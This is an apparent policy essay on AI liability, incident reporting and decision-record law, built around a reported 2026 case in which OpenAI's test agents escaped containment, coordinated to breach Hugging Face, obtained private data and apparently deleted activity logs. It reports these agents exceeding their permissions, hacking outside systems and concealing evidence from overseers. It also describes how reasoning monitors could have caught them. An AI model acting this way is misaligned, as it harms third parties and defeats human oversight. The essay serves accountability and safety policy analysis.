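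When a harm is irreversible, what the law punishes matters more than the length of the sentence. If an executive can be punished only after a catastrophe, the sentence she expects depends on her estimate of the danger and on whether a court would survive to try her. A law against releasing a model without a required test avoids both problems, because she only has to believe that someone will notice the missing test and prosecute her.

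With the figures used above, a 20-year sentence for causing the catastrophe amounts to an expected sentence of 29 days when the executive decides whether to run the test. A two-year sentence for skipping the test, with the same 0.5 chance of punishment, amounts to an expected sentence of one year. The difference is greater for an overconfident executive. If she thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, the expected sentence for causing it falls to about 42 minutes, while the expected sentence for skipping the test is still a year. She may therefore run the test even if she considers it pointless.

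Slabe's offence therefore suits harms from which a society can recover. A prosecutor could use it to try a company whose agents had shut down a hospital network, and a court could then put the company on probation or order it to withdraw the model. The offence would do much less about a release that might end in a catastrophe, and it would not cover a near miss below the threshold. Slabe could partly meet this objection by also making it an offence to deploy a dangerous system without reasonable precautions, whether or not harm followed. He accepts strict liability for narrower breaches of this kind, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit.

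The lawsuits over attempts are the most useful part of the Hawley-Murphy bill for this purpose, because a court could order a company to switch off a hosted model before its agents succeeded. But an attempt normally requires intent, and the agents' intentions would raise the original problem again. The bill is also limited to hacking, so it would not stop a company from publishing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

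Florida is trying to act earlier under existing law. According to Dickinson Wright, its attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If he wins, the order would constrain OpenAI before another accident, and a violation would be easier to prove than recklessness.

The Sanders bill would apply early enough to address irreversible harm, since a prosecutor could act while the system was still in training. But it bans whole categories of research, so a laboratory could not proceed legally by testing its models first, as it could under a law against releasing untested ones. If the new agency took years to write its rules, the ban would hold back every useful system that would have appeared in the meantime. Violations would also be harder to detect, because a company announces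 a release but can train a model in private. Prosecutors would depend on inspectors, records of computing power and employees willing to report their employer.

### The case against, and the votes

Opponents of the bill mainly fear losing to China. At a Senate hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September, Senator Joni Ernst said the country had to keep innovating, and Senator Rick Scott warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). An article on the conservative site RedState, *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), objects on principle and compares the bill to holding a carmaker liable when robbers use one of its cars to get away.

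The comparison works well when a criminal directs an agent to attack someone, but badly when the agent chooses the target itself, because there is then no equivalent of the robber to arrest. Even in the first case, the Hawley-Murphy bill would punish only developers that had neglected reasonable safeguards against a danger they had reason to know about. The argument about China is stronger against the Sanders bill than against a duty to install safeguards, because the Sanders bill would stop American work outright while the government sought agreements abroad.

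Other critics think Congress needs less new law than it assumes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases against AI companies. But he did not oppose legislation, and LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death.

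None of these proposals was close to becoming law in late 2026. Reports disagreed about whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote only of plans. The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it. Sanders and Casar called theirs "forthcoming" in a September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. In *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, Tom's Hardware expected strong opposition from business-friendly Democrats and Trump's allies. The offence Slabe proposed comes from an essay, and no legislator has sponsored it.

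Congress is open to some criminal penalties for AI companies. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, parents of children who had died or been hurt watched the vote. A bill meant to prevent a future catastrophe has no victims yet who could attend.

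Any bill that has not passed by January 2027 must start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. EconoTimes reported in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) that they were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Hawley could be one of them. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

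## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: what review afterwards produced

The Hawley-Murphy bill followed an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet without permission, and hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing the individual steps. They were looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills. They obtained passwords and some private data. The data included five customer datasets, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". It was a near miss, because agents with these skills could have done far more damage if they had been pursuing something other than test answers.

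### What people at OpenAI decided

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to exchange and reaching the internet, but nobody stopped the work.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents had been cooperating, although the other team had seen signs of it more than a month earlier. By 8 July the agents were cooperating again.

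OpenAI had also decided to run these tests with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers. It had a reason to leave some out, since a test of hacking ability is not much use if a filter blocks every attempt. But monitoring the agents would not have interfered with the test. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run that software on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has since tuned its monitoring with hindsight.

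The test's design made matters worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task seems impossible.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters. It began stopping the tests, linked them to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. But California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging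 Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

About seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests. The people in charge could have intervened on any day in that period, as with the 737 MAX between its two crashes. OpenAI then quarantined the model that had led the attack and paused some of its training.

### The reviews and who controlled them

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Result by mid-November |
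|---|---|---|
| August | A coalition of state attorneys general | A demand for transparency from OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page technical report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley | 16 questions for Sam Altman, then a hearing and a bill |
| 21 September | A scientific panel set up by the United Nations | A brief without recommendations |
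| September | California's attorney general | An investigation, a subpoena and, on 16 November, a lawsuit |

OpenAI published a long account of its own failures within seven weeks of the attack, whereas the courts did not finish dealing with the Boeing families' objections until more than seven years after the second crash. But OpenAI had a good deal of control over what outsiders could examine.

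METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR employees and a Redwood contractor wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the May warning or the first response to the outage, which were two of the best chances to prevent the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had been open about having agreed to answer a specific set of questions, not to find the root cause.

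*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts from all regions, draws on what the two companies disclosed, METR's investigation and wider research. Its agreement with OpenAI about what happened is therefore not independent confirmation. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also concluded that OpenAI's attack showed first of all that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a judgement OpenAI had less reason to volunteer. The panel was more worried that training had led agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they were doing.

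Politicians asked broader questions. In August the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accused the company of failing to test its technology responsibly. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate requests for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026) and wanted Altman himself to answer his 16 questions (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was also investigating.

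Australia complained separately that OpenAI's models had breached public health service websites there in June and read non-public files, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The breach involved Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and led to a parliamentary hearing.

California's investigation went furthest. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A judge can now settle that dispute by ordering the company to hand over documents. The lawsuit over the Gulf oil spill similarly revealed the telephone call that BP's investigators had omitted.

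### Good records of the agents, poor records of the people

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote before acting, so investigators could follow how some agents objected to attacking a real company and how others persuaded themselves to do it. The Rogers Commission had no comparable record of the half hour in which Thiokol's managers changed their minds with the line muted.

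OpenAI's account is much vaguer about its staff. It does not identify who saw the agents' messages in May, whom they told, or who approved the restart in July. OpenAI says only that it is still reviewing the process. The account therefore explains more about why an agent attacked Hugging Face than about why a manager let the tests continue. Deterrence depends on knowing why the manager did so, because a court can punish only the manager or the company.

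The records of the agents also had gaps. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, almost two months before the July breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers told Reuters the activity went beyond what the company had described in August. Wiedermann-Moeller thought that catching the probing in May could have prevented the breach. This is uncertain, but OpenAI would at least have known that its agents were targeting outside companies.

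The security firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 government and institutional websites, then deleted records of their activity or made them inaccessible. The firm could not tell whether the agents were covering their tracks or working around the limits of a test, Yeni Şafak reported. The UN panel's brief was less cautious about the hacking tests, describing agents "going to extreme lengths to conceal the evidence" of cheating, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

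Accident investigators have usually been able to assume that the equipment that failed, such as a rocket joint, could not alter the evidence. If AI agents can alter or delete the logs of what they did, a reviewing body is less likely to find out what happened, and the company running the agents has less to fear from a review. Laboratories could reduce this problem by storing logs where the agents cannot reach them. That would not help with the agents' written reasoning, which is useful only as long as they write down what they are really doing.

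### What other laboratories found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its whole collection of roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of them.

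Meta appears to have had a similar problem. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) lists Meta's models among those that escaped controlled environments, though the summary is software-generated and gives few details. OpenAI's spokesman claimed that every major AI laboratory had identified the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but Anthropic's search supports his claim to some extent.

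The most useful result of the review so far is probably that one company published an embarrassing account and another found failures of its own that it could then fix. No court or regulator had to punish anybody first. The UN panel makes the related point that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. If each laboratory kept its incidents secret, each would have to learn the same lesson separately.

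### A weak duty to report

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP, citing NBC News, reported that the company had made only 27 of those cases public. OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Straits Times. The law may not have required it to do more.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack hurt nobody. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met the condition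 about risk, and perhaps the one about testing too.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. These include death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act largely excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the model that led the attack never went on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part in the attack, so the exclusion may not cover all of it.

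Both laws are therefore better suited to disasters than to near misses. For irreversible harm, covering near misses matters more, because a near miss is the last point at which a report can help. Deaths caused by a company's model also need no special reporting law, because outsiders will usually notice them.

OpenAI published a disclosure policy on 16 September, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Two months later Bonta accused the company of stonewalling. His allegations are untested, but the dispute shows that a voluntary policy is a poor substitute for a legal duty, because OpenAI decides which events to disclose and nobody outside the company can check its list.

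### Who could impose a sanction

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but it seems not to have sued. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But when OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI laboratories depend on, has since bought Hugging Face, so a lawsuit would now set a supplier against one of its customers.

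That is a serious problem for Weil's near-miss damages, which depend on a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face had an injury, an admission from OpenAI and plenty of evidence, yet it still had little reason to go to court. Much larger damages might have changed its mind, but a company that does business with AI laboratories would have to weigh them against the future deals it could lose.

Criminal law was no easier to apply, because OpenAI can say it never intended the break-in. The company might have been reckless, but recklessness about an agent's behaviour is not clearly an offence, a gap Hawley and Murphy want to close.

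That left state governments to respond. Alabama opened an investigation, and Bonta's lawsuit was the first by a state over the attacks, Mint reported. Bonta relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

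He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts 80 losses of control, the total is $200,000, too little to matter much to OpenAI. If it counts every customer who relied on a misleading statement about safety, and there were a million of them, the total is $2.5 billion. A range that wide gives a company little guidance about how much to spend on precautions.

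Bonta also wants a court order requiring secure test environments and monitoring. This could matter more than the money, because it would apply before the next incident and OpenAI could violate it even if no one was hurt. But a state judge would have to decide what counts as a secure environment for models that can find previously unknown flaws.

### Did OpenAI behave differently afterwards?

OpenAI changed some of the practices that had failed. It now requires staff to monitor written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It has written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had existed in May and somebody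 had put the agents' messages in the most severe category, the tests might have stopped seven weeks earlier.

Containment failed again in September, when a research model got onto the internet despite the new controls. OpenAI paused training within days, whereas in the spring it had let the work continue for weeks. The company seems to have improved more at responding to escapes than at preventing them.

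A count of later incidents would not show whether OpenAI has become safer. Suppose agents escape ten times a month and staff notice two. If better containment halves the escapes and better monitoring catches four of the remaining five, recorded incidents double even though actual escapes have halved. OpenAI may have found some of its 80 incidents only because it had started looking.

The improvements are also hard to credit to deterrence. OpenAI had announced most of them by 26 August, before Hawley's inquiry and almost three months before California sued. It may already have feared sanctions, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But it had other reasons to act. Its agents had taken over part of its own network, its researchers were alarmed, and it expected its next model, Astra, to be better at hacking. OpenAI cites Astra as a separate reason for the new safeguards.

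The lawsuit's influence is just as easy to overstate, since it can have affected little more than the timing of OpenAI's move to outside evaluation. Altman had already promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. OpenAI named four evaluators on the day Bonta filed the lawsuit, according to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

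The months before the attack are more informative. Laws on hacking, negligence and consumer protection all existed in May, yet OpenAI did not switch on a monitor it already owned. BP likewise skipped a cement test that would have cost it far less than a blowout. In both cases, the people in charge did not expect their barrier to fail, so a penalty for its failure meant little to them. OpenAI had tested its barrier, but only against weaknesses it could think of.

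This is evidence that vague liability deters weakly. It is weaker evidence about a specific law, such as a requirement to monitor every test of a model's hacking skills, because OpenAI faced no such requirement. One attack also cannot show how often the existing threat of liability worked. If lawyers at another laboratory had insisted on monitoring in May, and the monitoring had caught the agents in time, there would have been no attack and no inquiry to record the lawyers' advice.

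California's case may also affect what companies are willing to admit. Bonta uses OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents as evidence against it, so lawyers for a laboratory considering a search of 141,000 transcripts may advise a narrower search or a narrower definition of losing control. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem for decades. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. A similar rule for AI could spare laboratories that report near misses quickly and punish those that hide them, which would make searching the transcripts safer for a company than leaving them unread.

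## Decision records: what laboratories would have to write down, and when

OpenAI has published an account of what its agents wrote to each other before they attacked Hugging Face, but it has not said who on its staff approved restarting the tests in July. A decision record would have to name that person, along with the evidence they relied on and any objections. People write such a record before they carry out the decision. Laboratories already have to write a lot about safety, but most of it amounts to a safety case, an argument that a model is safe enough to use. A safety case can be complete without recording disagreement, even from half the safety team.

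### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

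SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company generally uses risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model. The law doesn't require the company to say who approved a particular release or whether anyone objected, so an executive could overrule the whole safety team and still comply.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. John Bailey compares the state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments would also support a duty to record decisions, since it would leave laboratories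 free to decide what to do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. An earlier version would have required developers to keep detailed test records while a model was deployed and for five years afterwards. AEI criticised that version, arguing that the real danger lay in access to the materials for making weapons, not in AI. New York later rewrote the bill to follow California's law closely, but gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California allows 15 days. Dunne (2026) thinks the two laws and a newer one in Illinois were coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. New York's final version also covers the safety case but not the decision.

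The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For each of its most powerful models, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risks and gives the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders had any input. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about risk, but they need not compile this information until the Office asks for it. The Code doesn't require the company to name the person who made the decision to go ahead or describe the objections that person overruled. The public may see only a summary of the report.

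None of this guarantees that evidence survives an accident. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require companies to report incidents but don't say what evidence they must keep or what investigation should follow. In Europe, the duty to report a serious incident depends on how one reads a single definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says this uncertainty may be why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

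States might soon be unable to require decision records. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop them from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including risk transparency. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 that stricter state laws should stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). California still plans to do more. It has recommended new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

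### Who would sign, and what would they admit?

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, published in 2025 before SB 53 passed, would require a company to name a corporate officer responsible for complying with its safety framework. The company would confirm before each deployment that it had put the framework into practice, and keep every version of the framework for at least five years. Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance would be illegal. But the officer would not be responsible for the decision to release a model, so the chief executive could overrule her without leaving a record. The company would also have 30 days to correct a violation. It could supply a missing document in that time, but it could not take back model weights it had already released.

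*Catastrophic Liability* goes further and proposes that the US standards agency NIST ask developers to document how they trade risks against benefits, and why. The idea comes partly from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where people overlooked uncomfortable facts while complying with formal procedures. NIST's framework is voluntary, but American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if nobody in the industry was doing it. In 1932 a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio, although most tugs did not. A court might likewise expect a laboratory to keep decision records. Victims would still have to show that the missing record helped cause the harm, which is harder to do for a record than for a radio.

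The most complete proposal comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want a named person on every consequential decision. Their record has five parts: the source of the evidence, any objections and who raised them, the name of the decider, whether anyone could still halt or reverse the decision, and the eventual result. The company would write the first four parts before acting. The record would cover the release and also earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because those choices may have made the release inevitable by the day it happens.

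An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would learn that the record existed, who owned the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and what followed. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential, so that a junior employee could object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without punishment. They also don't want a challenger's pay or promotion to depend on the decision going ahead. SB 53 already shields certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam in *United States*.

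A serious accident, or credible evidence that the decision process had failed, would lead to a public review. The reviewers would judge the decision, not its outcome. They would ask whether the deciders had disclosed the evidence, admitted what they didn't know, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. Judging only outcomes encourages people to avoid difficult cases, much as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

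AI agents would need an extra entry, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved to other work. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, and a separate system would log the agent's actions.

Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in seeing laboratories adopt it. Their examples, from the jury to the engineer's stamp, are analogies, and they admit that these don't prove the same arrangements would work for AI.

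### A record for an imagined release

Suppose a laboratory plans to publish the weights of a model called M on 9 March. Its record might look like this.

| Entry | What the laboratory wrote | What a reviewing body could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Publish the weights of M at 10:00 on 9 March. Signed at 17:30 on 6 March. | Check that the record came before the release |
| Evidence | M gave little useful help with making pathogens in nine days of tests. Nobody tested a version with its safeguards removed. | Establish what the deciders knew they had not tested |
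| Challenge | The head of biosecurity testing asked for six more weeks to test such a version. She put the chance of a disaster at 1%. | Prove that the warning reached the deciders |
| Reply | A rival will publish a similar model in April. We put the chance at 0.01%. | Ask where the lower figure came from and whether the rival was really about to publish |
| Decider | The chief executive, against the advice of the chief scientist | Know whom to question |
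| Can it be stopped? | Yes, until the upload. Afterwards, no. | Rule out the excuse that nobody realised the release was permanent |
| What happened | Added on 21 March: users have published a version without safeguards. | Compare the result with the forecast before the next release |

If, two years later, someone used M to make a pathogen, a court could start with the reply to the challenge. The chief executive divided her expert's estimate by 100 without giving a reason, and she declined a six-week test that might have settled the disagreement. The remark about the rival is a better argument, because a delay doesn't prevent harm that others would cause anyway, and the court could check whether the remark was true. If the laboratory had run the extra tests and found nothing, it could use the same record in its defence.

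The record would be useful even if M never harmed anyone. Suppose the laboratory estimated that each of its releases had a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and five of the first 50 did. If the estimates were right and the releases independent, the chance of five or more incidents would be about 1 in 7,000. The people deciding on the next release would have good reason to distrust the laboratory's estimates.

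How much good records deter a company depends on the rest of the law. The hypothetical company in the earlier sections stands to gain $5 billion from a release that could cause a $2 trillion disaster. If good records raised the chance that a surviving court punishes it from 50% to 90%, the expected sanction would rise from $0.8 billion to $1.44 billion. That is still less than the gain, so the company would go ahead. Records would matter more if courts awarded Weil's near-miss damages. If a near miss is 5% likely, the company would expect to pay $5 billion without good records, which equals its gain, and $9 billion with them.

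A law could also punish a company for releasing a model without any record. As with a missing safety test, prosecutors would not have to wait for a disaster to bring charges.

### When central bankers learned they were on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provides some of the best evidence on how people behave once they know others will read what they said. Staff had taped its meetings for years to help write the minutes. Most members believed the staff then recorded over the tapes, but the staff had kept typed transcripts. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, told Congress about the transcripts in October 1993, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

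In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared what members said in the years before and after the discovery, using software that sorts words into topics by which words tend to occur together. Since other things also changed in the 1990s, they compared newer members with those who had spent longer at the Federal Reserve. Newer members had more of a reputation to make, so the prospect of publication should have affected them more.

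The newer members seem to have prepared better. In the discussion of the economy, they covered more topics and cited more numbers than before, relative to their experienced colleagues. But in the debate on interest rates they joined in less, and the topics they raised moved closer to Greenspan's. Hansen and his co-authors call the first effect discipline and the second conformity. To compare the two, they measured how often colleagues later took up the topics a member had raised. By this measure the newer members became more influential, which suggests that discipline outweighed conformity.

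The study could not show that influence on the conversation led to better interest rate decisions. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in a 2008 study that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993. Such conformity is more worrying at a laboratory. A committee that sets rates every six weeks can correct itself, but once a laboratory has published a model's weights, it is too late to raise an objection.

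Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan to hide challengers' names from the public might avoid some of this. Greenspan had always heard what his colleagues said, and the change in 1993 was that the public would read it too. But a laboratory's chief executive would still know who had objected, so hiding names from the public wouldn't help an employee who mainly feared her. Committee members also faced no damages or prison for what they said, so the Federal Reserve's experience may understate both effects at a company that could be sued.

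### Missing talk and missing messages

People can always have the real argument in private, as Thiokol's managers did before the *Challenger* launch by muting the conference call. A law can't sensibly require a laboratory to record every conversation, but it can require a written reply to every written objection before the release, and treat an objection answered only in conversation as unanswered. An executive could still persuade an employee not to write the objection down, which is one reason to let employees send objections directly to an outside body.

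The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could not recover about 5,000 WhatsApp messages from Boris Johnson's old phone, from a period that included the decision to impose the first lockdown. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, had deleted hers. Martin Reynolds, a senior official in Johnson's office, had switched on disappearing messages in one group a few weeks before Johnson announced the inquiry, and said he could not remember why. The inquiry still recovered a lot because other people had kept copies. It also had frank notes that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had written in the evenings and never meant anyone to read.

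Courts can penalize companies for deleting records. When the games company Epic sued Google, Judge James Donato found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted after 24 hours despite its duty to preserve them. He told the jury in 2023 that it could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost. But this remedy requires a lawsuit, and deletion isn't always deliberate. On the Alaska Airlines flight that lost its door plug, the cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anyone saved it.

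The record would be safer if it were put out of the company's reach before the decision takes effect. A laboratory that didn't want to hand over sensitive details could give a regulator a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but it would show if someone had later rewritten the record. It wouldn't stop the company from losing the file, so the law would still have to punish that. Five years is also a short time to keep the record of a permanent release, since people may still be running the model in ten.

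### Lawyers and defensive writing

American law generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. A laboratory could try to extend this privilege to its risk assessment by having its lawyers commission it. The privilege might apply even if the law required the assessment. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington protected the files of an internal investigation at the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root. Federal rules had required the investigation, but the court applied the privilege because obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. A law on decision records should therefore state that companies cannot withhold the records as privileged. The lawyers' advice could stay confidential in a separate document.

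Even a complete record can be useless if the people who wrote it were mainly protecting themselves. Executives may add so many reassuring documents that nobody finds the warning. Employees may object to every release so that nobody can blame them for the bad one. If a safety team has objected to all 40 of a laboratory's releases, the chief executive learns nothing from its forty-first objection. A one-page limit on the record would help with the first problem. To address the second, the rules could require an objector to give a probability and say what test would change her mind, as the head of biosecurity testing did in the imagined record. Later reviewers could then see whose warnings had been accurate.

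Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company might log a challenge only after it has decided, so the record would contain dissent that could not have changed the decision. They propose that laboratories publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A laboratory could inflate that number with trivial changes, but a count that stayed at zero for years would be hard to explain.

### What aviation protects

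People also write less honestly when they could lose money or a career over what they write. Aviation has dealt with this better than most industries, partly because of an accident in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

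The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots had reason to hesitate before confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days and had committed no other violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that pilots trust the scheme but doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented.

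AI has no arrangement that offers companies leniency for reporting incidents. SB 53 requires them to report certain incidents but doesn't promise any leniency for doing so. A law that offered leniency for promptly reporting near misses could always protect the employee who made the report, but protect her company only if it had kept an honest decision record.

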